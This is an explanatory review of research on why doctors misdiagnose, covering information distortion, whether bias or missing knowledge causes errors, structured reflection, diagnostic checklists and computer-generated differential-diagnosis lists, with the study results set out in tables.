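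It is also debatable whether the extra details were uninformative. Phang and colleagues cite a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for obesity, which means obesity should have lowered the estimate. But they also argue that obesity is uninformative because it is common and Cushing's syndrome is rare, so most obese people do not have the syndrome. They confuse the starting probability with the likelihood ratio, because most obese people would still not have the syndrome even if obesity doubled the odds of it. They give no ratio for the stretch marks or the blood sugar, so part of the increase in the estimate may have been justified.

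But the longer letter also reported normal muscle strength and otherwise normal skin, which if anything count against Cushing's syndrome. The residents had only 90 seconds per case and could not look anything up, so they may have relied on resemblance more than they would in a clinic.

### Chest pain after lifting a washing machine

Doctors can also misread findings that do distinguish between diseases. Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009), in *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, let 84 family physicians freely question a simulated patient. He was a 60-year-old former smoker whose chest pain had started a week earlier while he was lifting a washing machine. He thought he had pulled a muscle.

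If asked, the patient said that the pain came on while he was gardening, stopped when he rested, was getting worse and had spread to his right arm. His father had had a heart attack. His chest was tender to the touch, which suggested a muscle injury. Kostopoulou and colleagues had checked the findings against published studies and with a panel of experts, and considered the evidence fairly balanced between a heart problem and a muscle injury. Because a missed heart problem could kill him, they judged that a doctor should investigate that possibility even if a pulled muscle seemed more likely.

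Forty-seven physicians (56%) diagnosed only a muscle problem, and 45 of them sent him home with painkillers. These 45 requested 16 pieces of information on average, while the others requested 20. Only 37% of the 45 asked for a heart tracing, compared with 82% of the others, but they were more likely to ask to press on his chest (89% versus 64%). Like the medical students, they mostly looked for more information about one diagnosis.

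All the physicians had considered a heart problem at some point, so just reminding them of it might not have helped. The researchers later interviewed 52 of them, replayed the case, and asked what they had concluded from each answer. For each finding, the table shows how many of the physicians who had requested it took it as evidence of a heart problem.

| Finding | Physicians who allowed for a heart problem | Physicians who treated only a muscle problem |
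|---|---|---|
| Pain while gardening | 14 of 19 | 2 of 22 |
| Pain stops with rest | 12 of 15 | 3 of 13 |
| Pain is getting worse | 9 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
| Pain spreads to the right arm | 6 of 16 | 1 of 24 |

When people change their evaluation of new information to support the explanation they already favour, psychologists call it information distortion. One physician discounted the fact that rest relieved the pain because "like a sprain anywhere else, if you rest it, it will get better". Another explained the worsening pain by saying that torn muscles can get worse before they improve. A muscle injury could therefore explain the pain whether it eased or got worse. Of the 24 physicians in the muscle group who asked where the pain spread, 16 counted its spread to the right arm as evidence against a heart problem, although it is evidence for one.

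The physicians who treated only a muscle problem rated their certainty at 71 out of 100 on average, and the others rated theirs at 61. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the first group was less sure.

Some of these readings were reasonable. The researchers had deliberately made the gardening clue ambiguous, because gardening may or may not be strenuous. Muscle pain is also more common than heart disease among such patients. Nine of the 20 interviewed physicians who allowed for a heart problem still thought a muscle problem was more likely.

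The interviews took place after the diagnosis, so some physicians may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, avoided this problem by asking 102 physicians to rate each new finding as they read it. Each of three cases opened with information that favoured one of two diagnoses. When physicians initially leaned towards that diagnosis, 56% stayed with it after reading conflicting findings. Those who distorted the findings more were more likely to stay with it, although the confidence interval for that link only just excluded no effect.

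Physicians with more than ten years in practice distorted less than their colleagues. In the washing-machine case, experience had made no clear difference to the diagnosis.

### Were these choices really mistakes?

Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that the choice psychologists had counted as wrong is often the best one. Suppose a student treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each hidden percentage. The rash occurs in 84% of patients with disease A, and the student should expect it, on average, in 50% of patients with disease B. On these assumptions, the 84% figure carries some information by itself, because it already puts the chance of disease A at 84/(84 + 50), or about 63%.

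The student can now look up one more percentage before naming the disease. Learning how common the rash is in disease B would change the answer only if the figure were above 84%, and even 100% would raise the chance of disease B to just 54%. But if the student found that only 10% of patients with disease A had the fever, the chance of disease B would rise to about 75%.

Averaged over all possible values, looking up how common the fever is in disease A raises the chance of naming the right disease by 5.6 percentage points. Looking up how common the rash is in disease B raises it by only 1.0 point. Both figures come from applying the formulas of Crupi and colleagues to this case. By the same analysis, it is better to look at the other disease when the given percentage is below 50%. In an experiment where the given percentage was 35%, most participants made a choice consistent with this analysis.

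This objection greatly weakens the case against the medical students. By the same analysis, the competing-hypotheses rule gave the best choice in only one of Wolf and colleagues' three cases. The objection also makes the psychology students look less overconfident. Those who looked up a second fact about the same hypothesis were 68.5% sure, and on these assumptions about 63% would have been right.

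But doctors often know that two diseases commonly cause the same symptom, so they have no reason to expect it in only half the patients with the rival disease. The analysis also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, whereas missing a heart attack is much worse than missing a pulled muscle. Crupi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that people generally search for information well. Their argument also does not explain why physicians found pain in the right arm reassuring.

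The puzzles may exaggerate the problem in another way. According to *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012), earlier research suggests that people may compare hypotheses more readily when the information will help them choose between two actions. Doctors usually have to choose a treatment as well as a diagnosis, but having to choose both did not stop 45 physicians from sending the man with chest pain home.

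Trusting typical findings often works because a disease's typical symptoms are usually more common in patients who have it than in patients in general. That makes them a good reason to consider the disease, but they help much less in choosing between diseases that share them. Doctors often put two diseases on the same differential diagnosis because both explain the patient's main complaint. For example, stroke and inner-ear inflammation can both cause vertigo.

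Nobody has measured how often this misleads doctors in ordinary practice. Doherty and colleagues acknowledged in 1996 that judging the strategy outside the laboratory would require surveying real conditions.

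## Does slower thinking help, or better knowledge?

Some of the physicians who sent the man with chest pain home knew that his pain stopped when he rested, but did not count this as evidence of a heart problem. They might have caught the error by thinking again, or they might first have needed to learn which findings separate heart pain from muscle pain. Researchers have tested both remedies, mostly on residents working through written cases. Reflecting on a case helps somewhat, but it seems to work only if doctors know the distinguishing findings, and those who don't know them don't appear to feel less sure.

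### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge?

Medical researchers disagree about why doctors miss diagnoses they could have made. One side, whose best-known advocate is the Canadian emergency physician Pat Croskerry, mainly blames biased reasoning. On this view, doctors rely on fast intuition, which usually works but leads to predictable mistakes. They may favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, perhaps because they have just seen a similar patient (availability bias), or stick to an early impression despite later findings that conflict with it (anchoring bias). The proposed remedy is for doctors to recognise when these biases are likely and think more slowly.

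Much of the evidence comes from reviews of past errors. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Mark Graber and two colleagues examined 100 errors and identified 548 contributing factors in 93 of them, about six per case. Faulty thinking contributed to 74% of the cases and organisational problems to 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Graber's team attributed only about 3% of the errors to gaps in knowledge, according to *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020).

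In *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, Croskerry and Campbell (2021) reached a similar conclusion from 30 serious misdiagnoses in two emergency departments. They reconstructed each case with the doctor involved and counted 168 instances of bias, including anchoring in 16 cases and premature closure in ten. They found definite knowledge gaps in only five. They think doctors much more often know a disease well but fail to consider it.

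Critics think such reviews exaggerate the role of bias in errors and overlook the role of ignorance. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, argue that both fast and slow thinking produce errors, and that the underlying problem is a lack of access to the right knowledge.

Hindsight is one reason to doubt the counts of biases. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out the biases from a list. The physicians named 1.75 biases per case when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. They did not really agree on which biases were present.

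Croskerry and Campbell reply that a well-informed, objective reviewer can learn from hindsight without much distortion. But they knew that all 30 of their cases had ended in a wrong diagnosis, and they had no correctly diagnosed cases for comparison. Their count therefore does not show how often the same biases precede a correct diagnosis, which is the same gap as in the puzzle about the two islands. *Diversion and deviation* reports that accuracy was lower when doctors showed more biases. That comparison is more useful, though hindsight could exaggerate the difference too if the people identifying the biases knew which diagnoses were wrong.

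Gaps in knowledge are also easy to miss. One doctor in Croskerry and Campbell's collection did not consider a kidney stone in a patient with Crohn's disease and abdominal pain. He admitted he hadn't known that up to half of patients with Crohn's disease have kidney stones. If he hadn't said so, a reviewer could easily have attributed the error to premature closure.

Mamede and colleagues make the same point about a case from Graber's review. A doctor diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a patient whose high white-cell count was stable and came from a bone marrow disorder. The reviewers classified this as overestimating a finding, but the doctor may not have known that the disorder could cause such a count.

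Asking doctors can give a very different figure. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 residents analysed their own cases for a course on bias. All of them found biases, but 11 (46%, rather than 3%) also named gaps in knowledge. Neither cause is easy to establish after the error. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), which defends the bias explanation, acknowledges that doctors rarely record the steps of their reasoning and may not be aware of them.

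Part of the dispute is about words. If a doctor knows a disease but doesn't think of it, Croskerry and Campbell blame bias, while Norman and colleagues could call it a lack of access to knowledge. Experiments can test whether slower thinking or better knowledge reduces errors.

### Structured reflection

Structured reflection is a way of re-examining a case after making a first diagnosis. The doctor goes back to the case and follows these steps:

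1. Write down the first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings that should be present if it were correct but are missing.
3. Make the same three lists for each alternative diagnosis.
4. Judge how likely each diagnosis now seems, and switch if another one fits better.

For the patient with vertigo, a doctor might list vomiting and unsteadiness as evidence for an inner-ear inflammation, then list the same findings as evidence for a stroke. It would then be obvious that these findings don't distinguish between the two conditions. Writing the lists might also remind the doctor to examine the patient's eyes. But a doctor who has never learned that a normal head impulse test points towards a stroke would put that result in the wrong list, however long they reflected.

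Sílvia Mamede and colleagues in Rotterdam tested structured reflection in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). First, 36 internal medicine residents evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled an earlier case but had a different diagnosis. Finally, they diagnosed those four again using structured reflection. The table shows their average scores out of 4.

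| Residents | Look-alike cases, quick diagnosis | Other cases, quick diagnosis | Look-alike cases after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year | 2.03 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| Second-year | 1.55 | 2.19 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents showed the pattern expected from availability bias. They did worse on the look-alike cases and gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often as when they had not seen it before. Reflection made up about three quarters of the difference. The first-year residents did better on the look-alike cases, which availability bias does not explain.

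Reflection improved both groups' scores, but even afterwards the residents earned only a little over half the points. Every resident reflected, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the structured lists and how much from looking at the case again.

Later results are mixed. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which 79 residents diagnosed cases that came with a referral diagnosis. Reflection reduced how often they confirmed a misleading referral diagnosis, from 25.9% to 17.6%. But *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* cites an experiment on dengue fever in which reflection could not always correct errors caused by availability bias.

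### Are slower diagnoses more accurate?

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) found that 117 medical residents in the Netherlands and the United States took an average of 129 seconds to reach a wrong diagnosis and 115 seconds to reach a correct one, after adjustment for the length of each case. If haste caused most errors, the slower diagnoses should have been right more often. The researchers compared each resident's correct and wrong diagnoses, so the difference is not just due to faster residents being better at diagnosis.

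One possible explanation is that doctors solve easy cases both quickly and correctly. Staal and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the residents judged their own accuracy poorly. Those with higher average confidence were hardly more accurate than the others.

But that compares one resident with another. Each resident was about 12 percentage points more confident, on average, in correct diagnoses than in wrong ones, and rated the cases they got right as less complex, so the residents could tell to some extent which cases were hard. The experiment shows that a quick diagnosis is not in itself a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether the residents would have corrected their errors by taking longer.

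Staal and colleagues had also hoped to study errors caused by availability bias. They used Mamede's method, but seeing a look-alike case did not make the residents significantly more likely to repeat its diagnosis. In an exploratory analysis, they looked at the errors that matched an earlier case anyway:

| Diagnosis | Average time | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 seconds | 63% |
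| Wrong, same as the earlier case | 115 seconds | 54% |
| Wrong for another reason | 136 seconds | 47% |

If this pattern is real, a doctor who slows down only when a case feels difficult may miss these errors. But only 28 residents made them, so the figures are uncertain.

### Do doctors who know the distinguishing findings make fewer errors?

Mamede and colleagues measured knowledge as well as time in an experiment with 62 residents in Rotterdam. The residents again judged a few suggested diagnoses and then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled a disease they had just seen. For example, coeliac disease can look like inflammatory bowel disease.

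Afterwards, the residents took a rapid test. They saw the name of a disease and then 24 findings, one at a time, and had at most two seconds to decide whether each finding was associated with the disease. The researchers scored only the answers about distinguishing findings and used the scores to divide the residents into two equal groups. The table shows how many of the four cases the residents mistook for the look-alike disease.

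| Residents | After seeing the look-alike disease | Without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Less knowledge | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| More knowledge | 0.35 | 0.52 |

On cases that followed a look-alike, one group spent 79 seconds per case and the other 80, so longer thinking cannot explain why the better-informed residents made fewer errors.

The difference between 0.97 and 0.35 probably overstates the benefit of knowledge. The less-informed residents made more of these errors after seeing the look-alike disease, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The better-informed residents made fewer after seeing it, probably by chance. The researchers also could not assign knowledge at random, so the better-informed residents may have had other advantages. But they had spent about as long in practice as the others and did not do significantly better on cases without a look-alike.

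Each test question also covered only one disease, so a resident could correctly link a finding to coeliac disease without knowing whether it helps rule out inflammatory bowel disease.

### Teaching the distinguishing findings

To find out whether knowledge itself makes the difference, researchers have to teach it to some doctors and not to others. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 91 residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals to study either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice.

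The two-hour lesson adapted structured reflection for teaching. The residents diagnosed practice cases and listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis. They then underlined the findings that several diagnoses shared, circled those that belonged to only one, and wrote down which findings would help them decide. Finally, they compared their answers with tables completed by four experts and marked the distinguishing findings they had overlooked.

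A week later, the researchers showed each resident a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. The residents then diagnosed six new cases, three resembling each disease. The table gives their average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for partly correct answers.

| Cases | Residents who had studied these diseases | Residents who had studied the other group |
|---|---|---|
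| After a misleading look-alike | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Without a look-alike | 0.41 | 0.36 |

On the vulnerable cases in the first row, the lesson on these diseases raised accuracy by 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 27). Residents who had not studied the diseases also gave the look-alike diagnosis twice as often as those who had. Both groups had done the same kind of lesson, so general practice in careful thinking cannot explain the difference.

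Mamede and colleagues conclude that the lesson protected residents against availability bias, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that it improved their diagnoses. Across both rows, accuracy was about 0.40 for diseases the residents had studied and 0.30 for the others, and the researchers' significant interaction (p = 0.02) reflects this difference. The lesson seemed to help more after a misleading look-alike, but that extra benefit could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

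The bias itself was also hard to produce. Seeing a look-alike case had no significant overall effect on residents in any of the four experiments that used this method. Effects appeared only in subgroups, such as second-year residents or those who had not studied the relevant diseases.

The lesson may have worked partly by making the correct diseases easier to remember, since the residents had practised on them a week earlier. Comparing it with a lesson that covered the same diseases but left out the distinguishing findings would have tested this. Even the residents who had studied the diseases earned less than half the available points.

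### Equally confident with less knowledge

These results don't show whether doctors notice when they lack the relevant knowledge. Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, measured this in an experiment on anchoring. They tested 68 Dutch residents' knowledge of the findings that distinguish six diseases. A week later, each resident diagnosed six cases, three of which included early, striking findings that suggested the wrong disease. The researchers randomly chose which residents received the misleading version of each case.

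Residents with more knowledge fell for the misleading findings less often than those with less (p = 0.02), while the two groups did about equally well on cases without such findings. Residents as a whole took longer and felt less confident, on average, when a case contained misleading findings, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong. But on these cases, the two groups did not differ detectably in time (p = 0.88) or confidence (p = 0.96).

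Confidence therefore did not show which residents lacked the knowledge. If a supervisor checked every diagnosis a resident felt unsure about, the supervisor would check more of the misleading cases, which is useful. But the better-informed residents would be checked about as often as the less-informed ones, who needed it more. Looking for residents who took unusually long would have the same problem.

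This is what we would expect if the resident could not retrieve the missing knowledge, because thinking about the case for longer would not reveal that it was missing.

With 68 residents and three misleading cases each, the experiment could have missed a small difference in confidence. The comparison also combines correct and wrong diagnoses, so individual residents may have felt somewhat less sure when they were wrong. As in the earlier Rotterdam experiment, the researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it at random.

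Researchers disagree about what to call the error. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, a 2026 commentary, argues that a striking clinical finding suggests a specific disease, so doctors who stick to that disease may be showing confirmation bias rather than anchoring. The result about confidence would be the same under either name.

*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) offers some support to both sides. In eight problems, 30 physicians and 56 students had to work out the chance of disease after a positive test, given how common the disease was and how accurate the test was. Their scores ranged from −4 (wrong and very certain) to 4 (correct and very certain).

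Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. Specialists and senior physicians scored −0.15, significantly better than residents, who scored −1.24. People who did well on a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a common measure of reflective thinking, also scored better. But specialists and residents did equally well on the puzzles, so reflective thinking does not explain the specialists' advantage.

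Some of that advantage came from confidence rather than accuracy. On a problem about malaria, 84% of the specialists and 82% of the residents were wrong, yet the specialists had the better average score. They must have been less sure of their wrong answers or surer of their right ones. The sample included only 11 residents. The problems also supplied all the necessary numbers, so they did not test whether doctors notice missing information.

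### What should medical schools teach?

A general course on bias, like a checklist of biases, would be convenient because it could apply to any disease. Such courses are still popular. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) presents a lecture for emergency medicine residents and describes the evidence for bias training as mixed but generally favourable. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, a 2026 guide, still attributes errors largely to bias rather than to gaps in knowledge. It cites an experiment in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better than others on five cases, but the researchers had built those cases around common biases.

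Mamede and colleagues are less optimistic in their paper on the Brazilian trial. They write that earlier courses on reasoning sometimes made doctors more aware of biases, but did not reduce diagnostic errors in the studies that measured them.

Teaching distinguishing findings has better evidence behind it, but takes more work. A lesson on jaundice does not teach a doctor how to tell a stroke from an inner-ear inflammation, so teachers need separate cases and expert answers for each group of similar diseases. Mamede and colleagues tested the effect after only one week and expect doctors would need regular practice to keep it. They also point out that experienced doctors may already know many of these findings and benefit less.

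It is unclear how much such teaching would help with real patients. The written cases contained all the information needed for a diagnosis, but a doctor in a clinic has to gather it by asking the right questions and doing the right examinations. Knowledge could matter more there, because a doctor who knows that an eye examination can reveal a stroke has a reason to do one. But doctors in a clinic can also look things up or ask a colleague.

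Researchers have begun to look for these errors in real care. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) studied patients with heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath. It examined whether doctors were less likely to test for a blood clot in the lungs when the triage note mentioned heart failure. A comparison like this can detect the influence of an early note, but it cannot show whether the doctors who skipped the test knew which findings would have justified it.

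## Do checklists and lists of diagnoses reduce errors?

In experiments, a list of possible diagnoses can make people more accurate if it contains the right one. With real patients, neither printed nor computer-generated lists have clearly reduced errors. Checklists of questions about a doctor's own reasoning have mostly had no effect.

Checklists take less work than separate lessons on each group of similar diseases, because doctors can keep at hand a card or computer program that covers many groups.

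*Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) takes the idea from aviation, where pilots began using checklists routinely after a Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its pilot had forgotten to release the elevator locks. It also cites an international project that halved surgical deaths after introducing a 19-item checklist. But a pilot already knows how to release the locks and only has to remember to do it, whereas a doctor may forget a diagnosis or may never have learned which finding would reveal it.

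### Two kinds of checklist

An issue brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, divides diagnostic checklists into process-focused and content-specific ones. Doctors use a process-focused checklist to examine their own reasoning. One example is SLOW, whose letters stand for four questions, slightly shortened here:

- Sure about that? Why?
- Look at the data: what is lacking?
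- Opposite: what if the opposite is true?
- Worst case: what else could this be?

A content-specific checklist supplies medical knowledge, or at least reminds doctors of it. Matthew Sibbald, a cardiologist in Toronto, and two colleagues used this one for reading an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity:

1. Calculate the heart rate.
2. Scan the whole tracing to confirm the rhythm.
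3. Look for enlargement of each chamber of the heart in turn.
4. Look for signs of a poor blood supply, recent or old.
5. Check the lengths of three intervals in each heartbeat.

Lists of diagnoses are content-specific too. Ely wrote them for 46 common complaints and marked the diagnoses that doctors often miss. One of his patients was a 90-year-old woman with lung disease who was still short of breath after treatment. He and a resident went through the list for breathlessness, which prompted a blood test and then a scan that showed clots in her lungs. Ely and colleagues caution that many other reviews of the lists changed nothing, and many led to further tests with negative results.

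The SLOW questions can only prompt doctors to use what they already know, whereas a content-specific checklist can sometimes supply what they don't.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested the SLOW questions on volunteers from Britain, Ireland and North America, using written cases designed to induce bias. According to AHRQ, the questions had no effect on accuracy, and most experiments with process-focused checklists have found no significant benefit.

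The brief also describes an experiment in which Shimizu and colleagues compared the two kinds of checklist directly. Medical students became more accurate on difficult cases when they had a list of possible diagnoses, but not when they had a general checklist about reasoning. Using a checklist made them less accurate on easy cases, possibly because they changed answers that were already right.

### Reading heart tracings

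*Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013) tested the five-step ECG checklist on 15 cardiology fellows with 8 to 11 years' experience of reading ECGs. The fellows first interpreted 12 difficult tracings in their usual way. They then rechecked six without the checklist and the other six with it. The researchers counted each missed or wrong diagnosis as an error.

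| Second look | Errors before | Errors after | Readings improved | Readings made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checklist | 148 | 145 | 8 of 89 | 7 of 89 |
| With the checklist | 134 | 108 | 19 of 89 | 4 of 89 |

The fellows corrected about 19% of their errors with the checklist and 2% without it. Without it, a second look made a reading worse almost as often as it made it better. The fellows also spent longer on each tracing with the checklist (63 seconds rather than 35), so extra time may explain part of the difference. The checklist always came second, after the fellows had had more practice.

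About four in five errors remained after the fellows used the checklist. The fellows already knew all five steps, and said they normally used something similar for about two thirds of tracings. The checklist probably helped them notice things they had skipped, but not recognise anything they couldn't recognise before.

A later experiment did not replicate this success. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, randomly assigned 61 trainees to a checklist about bias, a checklist about the content of the tracing, or no checklist. Each trainee read 20 ECGs, half of which came with features meant to mislead them. These features increased errors, but neither checklist significantly reduced errors compared with no checklist. The trainees revised only 97 of 1,220 readings. The tracings were also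 easier than those used in 2013, so there were fewer errors to correct.

*Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* (Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed checklist with doctors who were not heart specialists. Thirty-one primary care paediatricians in the Balearic Islands read the same ten ECGs from children, five of which showed a condition that can cause sudden death. Seventeen of the paediatricians had a checklist of ten abnormalities, most with exact limits, and the diseases each might indicate.

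The paediatricians with the checklist detected 72.5% of the dangerous tracings, compared with 79.2% for those without it. Specificity was 83.3% with the checklist and 79.8% without it. The likelihood ratio for an alarming reading was 4.4 with the checklist and 3.9 without it. All these differences could easily be due to chance. The exact figures may also be unreliable, because the paper reports 140 readings but 155 referral decisions for the group without a checklist.

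Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist may not be enough when doctors lack expertise in the subject. Their checklist includes a "delta wave", a slurred start to the heartbeat's main spike. The checklist names this distinguishing finding, but a paediatrician who cannot recognise it will tick "no" whether or not the tracing contains one.

Reviews of all kinds of checklist have found similarly mixed results. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, by Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, identified 14 checklists that researchers had tested for their effect on diagnosis. Seven helped, six did not, and one had mixed results. Four of five before-and-after studies reported an improvement, compared with two of six randomised trials. The before-and-after studies may overstate the benefit, because people can improve simply through practice or a second look at the same case.

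In one of the two successful randomised trials, doctors reading X-rays that each showed several abnormalities found 50.1% of the abnormalities with a checklist and 41.9% without one. Al-Khafaji and colleagues also report that checklists with concrete tasks, such as measuring an interval, worked more often (five of seven) than those aimed at the doctor's thinking (four of ten). *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies of checklists and similar aids and estimated a small improvement in accuracy.

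### When the right diagnosis is missing from the list

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested what happens when a checklist omits the correct diagnosis. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, the students watched a 30-second video, chose from 30 tests and interpreted the results. They then gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 10 to 100.

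Thirty students gave only a final diagnosis. Another 31 first had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining 29 did the same using a list of 17 diagnoses. For each of these 29 students, the list included the right answer in three of the six cases. The researchers used two versions of the list, so that the right answer to each case was included for some students and missing for others. They warned the students that the list might be incomplete.

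In the table, the last column treats the confidence rating as a percentage, which is only roughly right.

| Students | Wrote down the right diagnosis | Chose the right diagnosis | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | not asked | 49% | 59 | 10 |
| Prompt to write down alternatives | 69% | 53% | 65 | 12 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 | −2 |
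| List without the right diagnosis | 66% | 43% | 68 | 25 |

The prompt alone did not significantly change accuracy. A list that contained the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 26 percentage points. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, accuracy was 6 points lower than with no help, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Students' confidence rose significantly whether or not the list contained the answer. Those given an incomplete list were about as accurate as students with no help, or slightly less accurate. They were overconfident by about 25 points, compared with 10 for students with no help. About 9 of the 15 extra points came from higher confidence and 6 from lower accuracy, though the fall in accuracy is uncertain.

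A list of diagnoses that omits the true one can lead to the kind of confident error it is meant to prevent. A doctor who has considered 17 possibilities and rejected 16 could reasonably feel thorough, and nothing on the list would show that the true diagnosis was missing.

With these figures, students who used an incomplete list would still do better overall than students with no help if the list contained the right diagnosis in more than about one case in five. But the benefit would go to patients whose diseases were on the list, while for other patients doctors would be more confident but no more accurate.

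The experiment also helps to separate failing to think of the right diagnosis from thinking of it but not choosing it. Students who received only the prompt failed to write down the right diagnosis in 31% of cases. In about another 16%, they wrote it down but chose something else, assuming they wrote down every diagnosis they later chose correctly. When students received a list that included the right diagnosis, those figures were 11% and 14%. The list therefore helped students think of the right diagnosis but did little to help them choose it.

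The lists also did not lead students to gather different information. Students in every group used 22 to 24 of the 30 tests on average, and the tests they chose were about equally relevant. Since they could request nearly everything freely, a list might have more effect in a hospital, where doctors must decide which tests are worth doing. Kämmer and colleagues also caution that the cases were typical examples of common diseases, so the students probably found some hard because they lacked knowledge.

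### Lists of diagnoses with real patients

In a small trial published in 2015, Ely and a colleague at the University of Iowa tested printed lists of diagnoses in a clinic and an emergency department. They randomly assigned 14 physicians to use the lists or work as usual, and followed 100 patients for a month. After taking the history and examining the patient, physicians with the lists read aloud about 22 possible causes of the patient's main symptom, usually with the patient present.

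AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* reports an average error rate of 11.2% among physicians with lists and 17.8% among the others. The difference was not significant (p = 0.46), but the trial was far too small to rule out a useful benefit. After reading the list, physicians considered an average of 6.5 possible diagnoses, up from 4.3. But the list led a physician to replace a wrong diagnosis with the right one in only one of 53 patients. That patient's swollen legs were a side effect of medication rather than a result of kidney failure.

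One correction among 53 patients is about 2%, much less than the 6.6-percentage-point gap between the groups. If the rest of the gap was real, it must have had another cause. For example, physicians who knew they would soon have to read out a list may have thought harder beforehand.

Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) tested computer-generated lists of diagnoses in a much larger trial, DDX-BRO, reported in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*. Four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without a program called Isabel Pro. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. During the periods with the program, a resident took the history, examined the patient and entered the findings into Isabel Pro, which returned a list of possible diagnoses.

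The researchers looked for four signs of a possible diagnostic problem: death, unplanned medical care or a changed diagnosis within about two weeks, or an unexpected transfer to intensive care within a day. At least one occurred in 18% of patients in each group (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30).

This was an imprecise measure of misdiagnosis, because a patient can need unplanned care even after a correct diagnosis. Emergency consultants who reviewed a sample of records found a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis in 54% of patients with one of these signs and 4% of those without.

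The diagnosis later changed, the most direct sign that it had been wrong, in 7% of patients with the program and 9% without it. This difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from roughly half the odds of a changed diagnosis with the program to slightly higher odds. Unplanned care within a week was more common with the program (10% versus 7%). The trial fairly convincingly rules out a large overall benefit, but not a modest reduction in wrong diagnoses.

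### Why did the program make so little difference?

Low use does not explain this result, even though doctors often ignore diagnostic software. Nurses reminded the residents at least twice if necessary, and the residents used the program for all but 40 of 559 patients. Excluding those 40 did not change the conclusion. Some residents may have entered the findings just to comply, although Hautz and colleagues say questionnaires and computer records suggest that the residents almost always used the program as intended.

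Another possibility is that the lists often left out the right diagnosis. Hautz and colleagues planned to publish separately how often this happened. They chose Isabel Pro because it had the best record in an earlier review, *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (2016), with a pooled accuracy of 89%. That review also lists four results for how often various programs put the right diagnosis in their top ten, ranging from 44% to 78%.

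Later tests also found that the lists often left out the diagnosis. In *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* (2022), Isabel and a second program found the expert diagnosis in about half of the cases. On the 50 hardest, two doctors who were not specialists in the relevant fields found it in 28%. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025) tested an older type of program and two language models on 36 cases without laboratory results. The program's list contained the diagnosis in 56% of cases, and the language models' lists in 42% and 39%.

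Omissions on this scale are serious for the patients affected, but they probably don't explain why the program had no overall effect. Based on the Berlin figures, a list containing the right diagnosis half the time should raise accuracy from 49% to about 59%. Practising doctors would gain less than students because they think of more diagnoses unaided.

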